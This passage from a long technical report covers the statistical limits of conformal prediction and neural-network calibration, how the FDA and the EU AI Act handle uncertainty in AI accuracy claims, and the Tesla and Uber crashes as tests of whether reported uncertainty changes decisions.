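So a method with this guarantee is no more informative than one that ignores the data and reports "any length at all" nine times in ten and an empty set otherwise. This is true even when the real journeys are perfectly regular, because the guarantee must also hold when they aren't. Asking only for a range around the average or median outcome at a given input, instead of a prediction interval, doesn't help much. *Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control* (2025) lists similar impossibility results for such ranges.

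Barber and colleagues considered a guarantee stronger than average coverage but weaker than coverage for each individual. It requires 95% coverage for every group that makes up at least a tenth of the population, however the group is defined. A crude way to achieve this is to run ordinary conformal prediction at 99.5%. Even if all the misses fell on a single group making up a tenth of the population, that group's miss rate would be only 5%. They prove that, without assumptions about the distribution, no method with this guarantee can produce intervals that are substantially narrower on average. At 99.5%, the supplier would need at least 199 calibration cases to get a finite interval. The intervals would be 43% wider than at 95% if the errors follow a bell curve, and could be many times wider if there are occasional very large errors.

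### Guarantees for named groups

It is impossible to guarantee coverage for groups that nobody has specified. But if the bus company names its groups before calibration, such as routes, it can run the algorithm separately for each one. The proof still holds because journeys on the same route are exchangeable with each other, so each route has its own 90% guarantee.

Calibrating each route separately leaves less data for each one. Suppose the company has 999 calibration journeys. With ten routes of about 100 journeys each, the standard deviation of coverage on any one route is about 3 percentage points, compared with 0.9 for the undivided set. With 111 routes of nine journeys each, the margin for a route is its largest recorded error, and the standard deviation is 9 points. With only eight journeys on a route, the interval is infinite. Finer groups also don't guarantee coverage for individual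 journeys, since 90% coverage on route 12 can hold even if the intervals miss on every snowy journey there.

For classifiers, the groups can be defined by the true label. Angelopoulos and colleagues set a separate threshold for each label, so that a tumour classifier's sets would contain "malignant" for at least 90% of the malignant images. An overall guarantee wouldn't ensure this if malignant images were rare. In *Sample-Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction*, Duchi studies a method for groups that the developer defines by features of the case. The method fits the margin as a function of those features on held-out data, which gives approximate coverage for those groups.

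### When the new cases differ

Exchangeability is the assumption most likely to fail in use. How much of the guarantee survives depends on what people know about the change.

Tibshirani and colleagues deal with covariate shift, in which only the mix of cases changes. They give each calibration error a weight w(Xᵢ), which measures how much more common such cases are in the new data. Suppose the company calibrated on 90 short journeys and 10 long ones, and under a new timetable half of all journeys are long. Each long journey then counts nine times. The share of the total weight that goes to calibration case i is

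pᵢ = w(Xᵢ) / (Σⱼ w(Xⱼ) + w(x)),

where x is the new journey. The remaining share, for the new journey itself, goes to an infinite error. The margin q is the smallest error at which the accumulated shares reach 1 − α. If a new journey is so unusual that its own share is above 10%, a 90% interval becomes infinite, which at least warns the user.

The method was tested on 1,503 noise measurements from NASA aerofoils. Each of 5,000 trials used a quarter of the data to fit a linear model, a quarter to calibrate it and the rest for testing. Another test set over-represented certain aerofoils and frequencies.

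| Test data and method | Average coverage (target 90%) |
|---|---|
| No shift, ordinary method | 90.2% |
| Shift, ordinary method | 82.2% |
| Shift, true weights | 90.8% |
| Shift, estimated weights | 91.0% |

To estimate the weights, they trained a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones, as Elder and colleagues later did at IBM. This requires many new inputs but none of their outcomes. Weighting reduces the effective number of calibration cases to (Σw)²/Σw². For the bus company, this is 180²/900, or 36 instead of 100, so coverage varies more from one calibration to another. If roadworks slow every journey, the inputs look the same as before, so the weights don't adjust for the delay.

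A system can also cause the shift itself. If a model chooses which chemicals a laboratory tests next, the new inputs depend on the data the model has already seen. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) extends earlier weights for one round of such feedback to several rounds.

Often nobody knows how the data have changed. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, therefore ask how much coverage a user could lose. They fix weights wᵢ between 0 and 1 in advance, usually giving recent cases more. If the cases are independent,

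lost coverage ≤ 2 Σ wᵢdᵢ / (1 + Σ wᵢ).

Here dᵢ is the *total variation distance* between the distribution that produced case i and the one that produces the new case, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any event. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. With equal weights, the bound applies to the ordinary method, so slight violations of exchangeability can lower its coverage only slightly.

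Suppose the distribution drifts by at most 0.0001 with each journey, and each journey counts 1% less than the one after it. The loss is then at most 2 × 0.0001/0.01, or 2 percentage points. The bound is looser after an abrupt change. If the roadworks began 100 journeys ago, the best available bound on the loss is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37 points. After 300 journeys it falls to 5 points.

Barber and colleagues tested both methods on Australian electricity data from 1996 to 1999, predicting transfers between two states at 3,444 points in time. The target coverage was 90%. The ordinary method covered 85.2% and the weighted method 89.0%. When the model itself also gave more weight to recent data, coverage was 89.3% and the intervals were narrower than the ordinary method's. As a control, they shuffled the data into random order, which made it exchangeable, and the ordinary method covered 89.9%. In another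 test, they used US counties in the Eastern time zone to predict changes in the 2020 Democratic vote in counties elsewhere. The ordinary method, with the same kind of linear model, covered only 74.3% of those other counties.

The bound doesn't give a user a number to rely on, because calculating it requires knowing how far the distribution has moved. Barber and colleagues say that the bound is meaningless when the distances are large, and that no method can guarantee coverage for a case that is nothing like the data.

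An online method by Gibbs and Candès (2021) needs no estimate of the shift. It adjusts the miss rate it aims for after each outcome:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − missₜ),

where missₜ is 1 if the last interval missed and 0 otherwise. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.01, a miss lowers αₜ by 0.009 and so widens the next interval, while a hit raises αₜ by 0.001. These steps balance only if there are nine hits for every miss, so the long-run miss rate approaches 10% however the data behave. That suits a bus company, which learns the length of each journey within the hour, but not a lender who waits years to see whether a borrower repays. The long-run average also says nothing about when the misses happen, and they could all come in the first week of the roadworks.

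### Networks' own confidences

Another approach is to correct the probabilities that a neural network assigns to its answers. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) showed why this was necessary by comparing a small network of a 1998 design with a 110-layer network of a 2016 design on photographs in 100 categories. The newer network had a lower error rate (30.6% against 44.9%), but its average confidence was much higher than its accuracy, while the older network's average confidence roughly matched its accuracy.

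They measured this with the *expected calibration error*, which sorts the answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bins. For the 110-layer network it was 16.5%. A correction called *temperature scaling* reduced it to 1.3%. The network computes a raw score for each category, then converts the scores into probabilities. Temperature scaling divides every score by one number T, chosen on held-out data, before the conversion. If two categories have scores of 4 and 0, the network is 98% confident in the first without scaling and 88% confident with T = 2.

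Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues found in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) that some of the most accurate image models of the time were also among the best calibrated, so progress need not lead to overconfidence. But Rabanser and Papernot found in 2025 that temperature scaling does little to help systems hand over the cases they would get wrong.

Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, tested whether such corrections still work under distribution shift. They trained networks on clean images and tested them on images corrupted in 16 ways, such as blur, noise and fog, at five levels of severity each. On small photographs in ten categories, the median calibration error over the 80 combinations of corruption and severity was about 13% for a plain network, 5% after temperature scaling and 4% for an *ensemble*, which averages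 the predictions of several networks. In the worst quarter of combinations, the errors were at least 29%, 18% and 11%. Good calibration on clean images therefore did not reliably carry over to corrupted ones, and the ensemble degraded least.

Conformal prediction has the same weakness. Mehrtens and colleagues found in 2025 that its coverage failed on tissue images from new clinics. A developer can use held-out data from the old clinics to choose T or q, but can't learn from that data how large the errors will be at a new clinic.

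### Is it the right promise?

Ben Recht, a computer scientist at Berkeley, has argued that conformal prediction guarantees something users don't need. Jessica Hullman (2024), in *When do we expect conformal prediction sets to be helpful?*, sets out his objections and accepts most of them. Recht argues that people want coverage for the case in front of them, but the method guarantees it only on average across cases. He also objects that decisions based on the intervals can change the data and so violate exchangeability, and that researchers pay too much attention to coverage and too little to whether the intervals are narrow enough to use. Finally, he thinks the accuracy of the intervals hardly matters if people can correct a bad decision later.

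Hullman disagrees with that last point, and medical practice supports the objection. A doctor can change a treatment, but often only to one that would have worked better if started earlier. Hullman mainly replies that the value of a prediction set depends on what a person would otherwise have. For example, a doctor using a neural network to help diagnose a skin condition might otherwise see a list of the three most likely diagnoses. That list is always the same length, while a conformal set grows when the prediction is less certain and comes with at least an average guarantee. The set may also remind a hurried doctor of a diagnosis that a single answer would have left out. Trials with people are needed to test whether such sets improve decisions.

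A set alone is still a poor basis for some decisions. *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets* (2026) starts from the observation that a coverage guarantee doesn't determine how to act, and Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, call the link between coverage guarantees and decision makers' goals murky. In Bhatt and colleagues' cancer example, the doctor should act on any probability of cancer above about 1%. A set with 90% coverage can leave out melanoma when its probability is 5%, so a doctor who checked only the conditions in the set would miss cancers above the 1% threshold. A 99% set would help, but it would also contain many more harmless conditions. The probabilities themselves would be more useful here, if they were reliable.

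A newer objection is that the method discards information. In *Marginally Useful*, Cotton (2026) shows that the common practice of pooling the errors from all cases to describe the uncertainty of each one guarantees both coverage and a loss in the *logarithmic score*, which rewards a forecast for giving high probability to what happened. More data won't remove that loss. Suppose half of all journeys have errors spread evenly within 1 minute either way and half have errors spread evenly within 3 minutes. A forecaster who knows which kind is coming can assign about 37% more probability density to the actual outcome, on a geometric average, than one who uses the pooled errors. Measures of error that adapt to the case, such as Sᵢ/σ(Xᵢ), can narrow this gap, so the objection is much stronger against the basic version than against conformal methods in general. In *Loving, hating, and sometimes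 misinterpreting conformal prediction for medical decisions* (2024), Hullman complains that critics often dismiss every conformal method because of what the simplest one can't do.

The best argument for conformal prediction is that other methods need stronger assumptions. The impossibility theorem applies to every method, so anyone who offers a narrow 90% interval for one particular patient must assume something about how outcomes are distributed. That assumption may be reasonable, and a doctor who knows the disease well may prefer it. But it is often hard to check, whereas buyers can test a conformal system on their own cases by counting how often its intervals miss in each group.

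This is a stronger defense of the theorem than of how suppliers may advertise it. "Guaranteed 90% coverage" sounds like a statement about the next patient. To judge the claim, a buyer needs to know how many calibration cases the supplier used, where and when they were collected, and which groups have their own guarantee.

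## What regulators ask of medical devices and high-risk systems

Unlike buyers, regulators can keep a system off the market until its supplier explains how it was tested. So far, they have mostly asked how well a system performs on average. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which reviews medical devices, wants a confidence interval around every performance figure. The European Union's AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems to declare the systems' accuracy, but its provisions on accuracy do not mention uncertainty. Neither the FDA nor the Act requires a system to report how uncertain it is about individual cases.

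### Intervals around every performance figure

The main American document is the FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), a draft guidance on what companies should include when they apply to sell a device that contains AI. In the labelling section, the agency writes, "All performance estimates should be provided with confidence intervals." In FDA guidance, "should" marks a recommendation rather than a legal requirement, so a company can take another approach if it satisfies the underlying statutes and regulations.

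The guidance was still a draft in October 2026. The FDA had put the final version on its lower-priority B-list for fiscal 2026. It is now a top priority for fiscal 2027, according to *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026), so the agency aims to finish it by the end of September 2027.

The draft is much more demanding than a FactSheet or a model card. The FDA wants results broken down by patients' sex, age, race and disease severity, and by hospital and type of equipment. If users can change the *operating point*, the threshold at which the device raises an alert, the company should report performance at each setting. Reporting of this kind would have told the buyer of the fingerprint lock which error rate applied to the door.

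The agency also warns that if a study includes several scans of each patient, the interval will be too narrow unless the calculation accounts for the similarity between those scans. The 2,800 comparisons of 100 fingers had the same problem.

A device can also improve its score by rejecting difficult cases. The FDA imagines two phone apps, A and B, that use the same model to detect a skin disease, but A rejects more photographs as too poor to read. Suppose 200 patients have the disease. App B accepts all 200 photographs and detects 160 cases, or 80%. App A rejects 40 of the hardest and detects 144 of the other 160, or 90%. A looks better, but a confidence interval around its 90% would not account for the rejected photographs. The FDA recommends reporting how many cases the app rejected and recalculating as if it had got them all wrong, which lowers A's score to 144 out of 200, or 72%. The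 same check would suit any system that abstains.

### One interval, read by a regulator and by a doctor

The draft includes a sample application for a fictional device that screens for "Disease X" using a ten-second electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity. The company tests the device on 25,000 patients from five health systems, 5,000 of whom have the disease. It detects 4,200 of the 5,000, so its *sensitivity*, the share of patients with the disease that it detects, is 84%, with a 95% interval from 82.9% to 85%.

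The company had set a goal in advance that the lower end of this interval be at least 75%, and the device passed easily. If the company had tested only 60 ill patients and detected 50 of them, the sensitivity would have been almost the same (83%), but the interval would have been 72% to 91% and the device would have failed. The requirement therefore protects the regulator from approving a device that did well in a small test only by chance. The interval bounds the average sensitivity only among patients like those in the study, so the FDA wants test data from hospitals that had no part in developing the model, and suggests at least three sites in different parts of the United States.

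A doctor has the opposite question. Sensitivity is the chance of a positive result in a patient who has the disease, whereas the doctor has the result and wants the chance of disease. That also depends on the device's *specificity*, the share of healthy patients it correctly clears (83% here), and on how likely the disease was before the test:

odds after a positive result = odds before × sensitivity / (1 − specificity) = odds before × 0.84/0.17,

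odds after a negative result = odds before × (1 − sensitivity) / specificity = odds before × 0.16/0.83.

| Patient's risk before the test | Result | Risk after the test |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | Positive | 9% |
| 20% | Positive | 55% |
| 60% | Negative | 22% |

All three rows have the same sensitivity and interval. The middle row matches the study, in which 20% of patients had the disease. At a clinic that screened healthier people, about ten in eleven alerts would be false. The last row shows why the sample label warns doctors not to rule out further tests after a negative result in a high-risk patient.

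Even the 55% is an average over everyone the device flags. The FDA calculates that among 1,000 patients, the device would correctly flag 168 and wrongly flag 136. Suppose half of these 304 patients had a strong signal on the ECG, and 122 of those 152 were ill. The other half had a weak signal, and only 46 of them were ill. The risk would be 80% for the first group and 30% for the second, but the doctor couldn't tell which group a patient was in, because the device reports only that the disease is present, that it is unlikely, or that the recording is too poor to read.

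The interval from 82.9% to 85% also doesn't account for errors in the study's record of who was ill. In the sample application, a patient has Disease X if an ultrasound scan shows a heart wall at least 15 millimetres thick. Two operators could easily measure the same wall as 14.8 and 15.2 millimetres, which would change the patient's diagnosis. The FDA asks companies to describe the uncertainty in this *reference standard*.

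Intervals matter most for the smaller groups, but the sample application has only placeholders for them because the FDA couldn't generate intervals for an invented study. A reader can estimate them. American Indian and Alaska Native patients make up 1.3% of the sample, or 325 people. If a fifth of them are ill, the reported sensitivity of 81.6% is based on 65 patients, and its interval runs from about 71% to 89%. For Native Hawaiians and other Pacific Islanders, the reported sensitivity of 83.6% is based on about 15 ill patients, and its interval runs from 59% to 95%. The study therefore can't show that the device meets the 75% goal in either group. The draft doesn't require it to, because the FDA expects enough patients for a firm conclusion about a group only when the company makes a specific claim about that group.

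The sample application also leaves uncertainty out of a comparison between devices. Nearly all AI devices reach the US market through *510(k)*, in which the company shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The sample summary states that the new device performs better than the older one. Its specificity is 83% against 81%, but if the two figures come from separate groups of patients, their intervals imply a difference of 2 percentage points, give or take about 3. Its sensitivity is listed as 87% against 82%, but the 87% comes from data the company used while developing the model. With the 84% from the independent study, the advantage is again 2 points, give or take about 4. The figures are invented, and the FDA recommends testing competing devices on the same patients, but a company that copied the sample could claim an improvement that its own intervals don't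 support.

### Uncertainty about a single output

In its draft, the FDA says information about the uncertainty of individual outputs is important because it helps the agency's reviewers interpret those outputs. The draft doesn't require the device to show the doctor a range or a probability with each result.

To measure this uncertainty, the FDA points to *precision studies*, which test the same patient several times. Repeating the test with the same operator and device shows how *repeatable* the output is, and changing them shows how *reproducible* it is. Suppose a device estimates the thickness of one patient's heart wall five times, as 13.8, 14.1, 14.0, 13.9 and 14.2 millimetres. The standard deviation is about 0.16 millimetres, or 1.1% of the average. If the wall is actually 16 millimetres thick, the estimates are very precise but all about 2 millimetres too low. The FDA notes that a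 precision study doesn't measure the reference standard, so a good result cannot show that the outputs are close to the truth. Some devices can't be studied this way because repeated tests would expose patients to too much radiation or the patient's condition changes from minute to minute.

Another recommendation goes further, asking that the public summary of an approved device describe the "statistical confidence level of predictions" and any other measures of uncertainty, "as applicable". A company could read this FDA recommendation as a request for calibrated probabilities or prediction intervals, or it could decide that an interval around the sensitivity is enough. The sample application suggests that the looser reading is acceptable. The draft's example outline of a model card has a line for the reproducibility of outputs, but the performance section of the completed card gives neither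 a reproducibility figure nor a confidence level for a prediction.

For devices that give a patient a risk score, the FDA's draft lists calibration plots, which compare stated risks with observed frequencies, among suitable evaluation methods. This is the closest the draft comes to a testable standard for individual outputs.

Devices that answer in free text are harder to assess this way, and the FDA has not yet proposed rules for them. In August 2026, it published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, to ask the public how it should evaluate and monitor devices that use generative AI (FDA, 2026). The agency states that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance.

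### Accuracy without uncertainty in the EU

Unlike the FDA's draft, the EU AI Act is binding law. It applies its strictest rules to high-risk systems. These include AI used in hiring, education, credit decisions and law enforcement, as well as AI in products such as medical devices that already need an outside assessment.

Three parts of the Act deal with accuracy:

- Article 15 requires high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy" and to perform consistently throughout their lives. The instructions for use must declare "the levels of accuracy and the relevant accuracy metrics".
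- Article 13 sets out what else the instructions must contain. This includes the level of accuracy that users can expect, any foreseeable circumstances that could affect it and, where appropriate, performance for particular groups of people.
- Annex IV lists the technical documentation that the maker must keep for the authorities. It covers test methods and reports, the "overall expected level of accuracy" and the degrees of accuracy for particular groups.

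None of them uses the word "uncertainty" or requires a confidence interval. A company that tested its system on 50 people and got 45 right could declare an accuracy of 90%, although the 95% interval runs from 79% to 96%. An authority might reasonably object under Article 13 that a result from 50 people doesn't establish the accuracy that users can "expect", but the text doesn't specify a sample size or confidence level. Article 13 also requires information that helps users interpret the system's output, where applicable. An uncertainty estimate for each case could meet this requirement, but so could an explanation of what the output means.

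The details may come from technical standards. In *Model Reporting for Certifiable AI*, Brajovic, Wagner and colleagues (2023) drew up reporting forms from a draft of the Act and described the draft's requirements as very abstract. At the time, European standards bodies were still writing the *harmonised standards* that would give companies and auditors specific things to check. Under Article 15, the European Commission must encourage better ways of measuring accuracy, working with metrology authorities among others. Metrologists regard a measurement without a stated uncertainty as incomplete, so this work could bring uncertainty intervals into European practice without a change to the law.

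The Act's rules for high-risk systems were due to apply in August 2026, or August 2027 for AI in regulated products. In 2026 the EU's legislators agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices.

The United States also has a general document, NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), which is part of a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. It recommends rigorous testing and performance assessment "with associated measures of uncertainty". This is clearer than anything in the EU's provisions on accuracy, but like the FDA's intervals, it concerns measured performance. NIST is less specific about single outputs. It asks organisations to document a system's "knowledge limits" and show that the system can fail safely when used beyond them. That is close to an argument for abstention, but the framework, which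 NIST is now revising, gives no method or threshold.

### What companies publish

Manufacturers have published far less than the FDA's draft recommends. Researchers scored the public summaries of 1,012 AI devices for transparency, and the average was 3.3 points out of 17. More than half of the summaries contained no performance metric, and therefore no uncertainty interval for one.

Summaries of the 691 AI devices that the FDA cleared up to July 2023 show a similar pattern. Only 24% gave a sensitivity, and 6% gave the share of positive results that were correct, which is much closer to what a doctor wants to know. Fewer than half gave a sample size, with a median of 300 people. If 20% of those 300 people were ill, the sensitivity would be estimated from 60 patients, as in the imagined small study that missed the company's goal.

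A public summary is only part of an application, so the FDA's reviewers may have seen intervals that the company didn't publish. Doctors and hospitals, though, have only the published information. Nearly all of these devices also came out before the draft guidance, so the figures don't show how companies respond to it.

A precise estimate of sensitivity also doesn't show that a device helps anyone. A screening tool may find more disease without improving treatment, or lead to further tests for many healthy people. In 2026, researchers found only three of 1,357 authorised devices with evidence of testing for effects on patients' health. The fictional company in the FDA's example sets no goal for its ECG device's effect on patients' health.

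One study found more recalls among devices that lacked information on clinical validation. This is a reason to examine such devices more closely, but it doesn't show that publishing the information, or adding uncertainty intervals to it, would have prevented the recalls. A device may have been properly tested even if its summary left the test out. Widely used devices also have more chances to reveal a fault, and large companies may be quicker to report one. If widely used devices or those from large companies also tend to have summaries that omit validation, the association would appear even if validation made no difference.

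Manufacturers recalled 40 of the 691 devices a total of 113 times. Software problems, including lost scans and wrong doses, caused about three-quarters of these recalls. A confidence interval for sensitivity doesn't measure the risk of such failures, which is another reason for caution. The absence of a recall doesn't show that a device is accurate either, because a hospital that never checks negative results won't discover the patients the device missed.

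Accuracy can also decline after a device goes on sale, as patients, equipment or medical practice change. The FDA encourages companies to monitor performance and recommends a plan for doing so, but it generally doesn't require the plan in a 510(k) application, the type submitted for 668 of the 691 devices. The interval on the label describes accuracy for the patients in the original study, so continued measurement is needed to show whether it still applies.

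### Should every output come with an uncertainty estimate?

The best argument for a requirement is that doctors decide about individual patients, and averages discard information they could use. In the ECG example, a doctor might send a patient with an 80% risk for an ultrasound the same day and put one with a 30% risk on a waiting list, but the device gives the same message for both. Many classifiers already calculate a score before converting it into a label, so a company may be withholding a number it has. Begoli and colleagues want medical AI to quantify its uncertainty as formally as nuclear weapons scientists do, and would regard the missing number as a basic omission.

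A regulator can check uncertainty estimates across a group of patients, though not for a single patient, who either has the disease or doesn't. If a device estimates a risk of about 75% for each of 400 patients in a study and 300 of them turn out to be ill, the observed rate is 75%, with an interval from roughly 70% to 79%. Comparing the estimated and observed rates is a reasonable test of whether the company's probabilities are well calibrated.

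However, estimating the observed rate in this test to within 5 percentage points can take up to about 385 patients for a single level of risk. Checking ten levels might take nearly 4,000 patients, and more if a company also had to check men and women separately. A typical study has 300 patients, so this would be a heavy burden, especially for a small company or a rare disease.

It is also unclear what the company would have to report. Kompa and colleagues' comparison of two heart patients showed that one patient can have a less stable risk estimate than the other but a more predictable outcome. A law that demanded "the uncertainty of each output" would therefore let companies choose whichever quantity looked better. Even a well-defined figure can fail on unfamiliar patients, for whom the company has no data to check it. A doctor may then trust a number showing high confidence more than a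 plain label. The FDA similarly warns that displays explaining a model's reasoning could "significantly mislead users" if companies design them badly.

Finally, if a device adjusts treatment automatically within seconds, the user has no time to respond, so a tested rule for when the device should stop is more important than a probability on the screen.

These objections count against a rule for every output of every system, but they are weaker against a rule limited to devices that report a risk or a measurement to someone who can choose what to do next. Regulators could require the makers of these devices to name the quantity being reported, show how often it was right in each important group, and repeat the check on patients seen after the device went on sale. The FDA's draft already includes most of these elements, among them calibration plots, results by group and monitoring plans. In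 a final version, the FDA could ask for them together and state that an interval around the average sensitivity does not count as the "confidence level" of a prediction.

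## Whether cars and people act on reported uncertainty

Navrátil and colleagues want AI to be "actionable" as well as trusted and safe, and an uncertainty estimate is actionable only if it changes what happens next. In May 2016, a Tesla Model S in Autopilot mode hit a truck that was turning across a Florida highway, and the Tesla's driver died. Kendall and Gal (2017), in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, blamed the car's vision system for mistaking the white side of the trailer for bright sky. They suggested that a system able to assign high uncertainty to that mistake might have made a better decision and would probably have avoided the crash.

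### Noise and ignorance in every pixel

Their method produces separate estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty for each pixel of an image. For the aleatoric part, a network that judges distances outputs both a distance ŷ and a noise variance σ². In the simplest version, the penalty during training is

(y − ŷ)²/(2σ²) + ½ ln σ²,

where y is the true distance. An error of 4 metres costs 8.0 if the stated variance is 1, 1.9 if it is 16 and 3.0 if it is 400. The cheapest answer is a variance close to the squared error that the network usually makes on such pixels, so it learns where images are noisy without anybody labelling the noise. Kendall and Gal found that this estimate was high for distant objects, reflective surfaces and the edges of objects.

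The epistemic part is the variance of the network's answers over 50 runs on the same image, with a different random part of the network switched off in each run. Adding the average noise variance gives the total uncertainty.

They trained networks on outdoor scenes and then tested them on both outdoor and indoor ones:

| Training images | Test images | Aleatoric variance | Epistemic variance |
|---|---|---|---|
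| A quarter of the outdoor set | Outdoor | 0.506 | 7.73 |
| The whole outdoor set | Outdoor | 0.485 | 2.78 |
| A quarter of the outdoor set | Indoor | 0.388 | 15.0 |
| The whole outdoor set | Indoor | 0.461 | 4.87 |

The aleatoric estimate fell slightly on the indoor scenes, so it couldn't be used to detect that they were unfamiliar. The epistemic estimate rose by 75% for the fully trained network and roughly doubled for the one trained on less data. But that second network's estimate was higher on familiar scenes (7.73) than the fully trained network's was on unfamiliar ones (4.87), so engineers would have to set a separate alarm threshold for each network. These figures are also averages over sets of images. A living room differs from a street far more than a white trailer does, and Kendall and Gal didn't test their networks on images from the crash.

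The method was also slow. One of their networks took 150 milliseconds to process an image, and sampling it 50 times often made it 50 times slower, or about 7.5 seconds per image. At 74 mph, the Tesla's speed, a car travels about 250 metres in that time. Faster chips and fewer samples would shorten the delay, but Kendall and Gal left real-time estimates of epistemic uncertainty to future work. They nevertheless end their paper by stating that such real-time tools could have averted the disaster.

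### What the Tesla was built to detect

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent agency that investigates transport accidents, described a different failure in *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017). It said that the Tesla's control system "was not designed to, and did not, identify the truck". The car's collision warning and emergency braking were meant for slow, stopped or braking vehicles ahead in the same lane. Its records contained no sign that it had detected any vehicle or object just before the crash. *Investigation PE 16-007 MY2014-2016 Tesla Model S and Model X*, by the US road safety regulator NHTSA, found no defect, because emergency braking systems across the industry were then designed to prevent rear-end collisions.

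The Tesla had a rule for objects that its camera detected but couldn't classify as vehicles. It could brake for them only if the radar detected them too. Under that rule, high uncertainty from the camera about a patch of "sky" would not have triggered the brakes alone. To make the car brake in that case, engineers would have had to change the rule as well as the camera's software, and accept more braking for bridges, signs and real sky.

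Restricting Autopilot to suitable roads would have been a much simpler safeguard. Tesla advised drivers to use it only on limited-access roads, where traffic doesn't cross, but the software let them switch it on elsewhere. The NTSB recommended that manufacturers make their systems enforce such limits, and noted that cars could already detect what kind of road they were on. Enforcing the limits didn't require estimating uncertainty for each pixel, because the weakness was known in advance. Uncertainty estimates are more useful for weaknesses that engineers haven't foreseen.

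The NTSB attributed the crash to the truck driver's failure to yield and to the Tesla driver's inattention and overreliance on automation. It found that Autopilot's design contributed to this inattention and overreliance. It also calculated that the two drivers had up to 10.4 seconds to see each other.

### Six seconds in Tempe

The second crash is a better test of the idea, because this time the software did detect the danger and showed signs of doubt about it. On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, where there was no crosswalk. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs what the software made of her:

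| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other (unknown object) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
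| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The software never labelled her a pedestrian. Whenever the label changed, it also stopped using the object's earlier positions, so it couldn't detect that she was moving steadily sideways into the car's lane. It treated anything labelled "other" as stationary, which meant it made its most definite prediction about the objects it had identified least precisely.

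With 1.5 seconds left, the software planned to steer around her. At 1.2 seconds that was no longer possible, and it detected an emergency. It then held off braking for one second, a delay that Uber called "action suppression", to check that the hazard was real or let the human operator take over. It did not alert the operator when the delay began. Uber had added the delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently.

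When the second was up, the software still couldn't avoid a collision within its braking limits. It wasn't designed to brake hard just to make a crash less severe, so it sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The car hit the woman at 39 mph. Uber had also disabled Volvo's own emergency braking while its software was driving.

The investigators' timeline gives labels rather than probabilities, but a label that changes every few tenths of a second is a sign of doubt. Acting on that doubt would have made a difference. The speeds and distances in the report imply that the car was about 48 metres from the point of impact when the label changed to "bicycle", 2.6 seconds before the crash. Braking within the software's limits, it could have stopped in about 42 metres. The label had begun to switch back and forth 3.8 seconds before the crash. If the car had braked gently from then, at 2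 metres per second squared, it would have reached the same point almost a second later, at about 24 mph.

Better uncertainty estimates alone would not have saved her, because the planner also needed a rule for what to do when the label was in doubt. Even if it had received "40% vehicle, 35% bicycle, 25% unknown", it could have acted on the most likely label and discarded the tracking history. A car that made an emergency stop for every flickering label would endanger the drivers behind it, but slowing down slightly would lose only a few seconds if the object turned out to be harmless.

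After the crash, Uber made two changes to the software, neither of which required a new estimate of uncertainty. The software kept an object's tracking history when its label changed, and it braked as hard as its limits allowed even if a collision was unavoidable.

The original design relied on the operator to handle emergencies. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force, but this operator was looking down towards a phone until about a second before impact. It named her distraction as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety culture as a contributing factor. The alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for anyone to act on.

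### Better trust, the same decisions

People with more time don't necessarily make better use of a confidence score. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) asked 72 people recruited online to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Each case came from 1994 US census data and listed eight facts, such as age, occupation and years of education. After 20 practice cases, each participant judged 40 more, choosing an answer first and then deciding whether to switch to the model's. They gained 5 cents for a right answer and lost 2 for a wrong one. Half of them saw the model's confidence, given as how many times out of ten it was right about similar people.

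Participants who saw the score switched to the model's answer more often when its confidence was above 80%, while those who didn't see it switched about equally often at every confidence level. The score therefore improved *trust calibration*, which Bhatt and colleagues call appropriate trust. But it did not significantly change the accuracy of the final decisions. On their own, the participants were right 65% of the time and the model 75%.

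Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the overlap between the model's errors and people's. People also had difficulty with the cases that were hard for the model, and on average they did worse than the model at every level of its confidence. Suppose a model is right on 55% of its doubtful cases and a person is right on 52% of them. The person should still follow the model, unless they can tell which of their own answers are right. If following the model is the best choice at every level of confidence, the confidence score can't improve anyone's decisions, however well they understand it.

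Zhang and colleagues also tried giving people information that the model lacked. For half the participants, the model didn't use marital status, the most important of the eight facts, and the researchers told them so. This made no significant difference either, but the test was weak because leaving out marital status lowered the model's accuracy only from 84% to 83%. With only 36 people on each side of the main comparison, the experiment could also easily have missed a gain of three or four percentage points.

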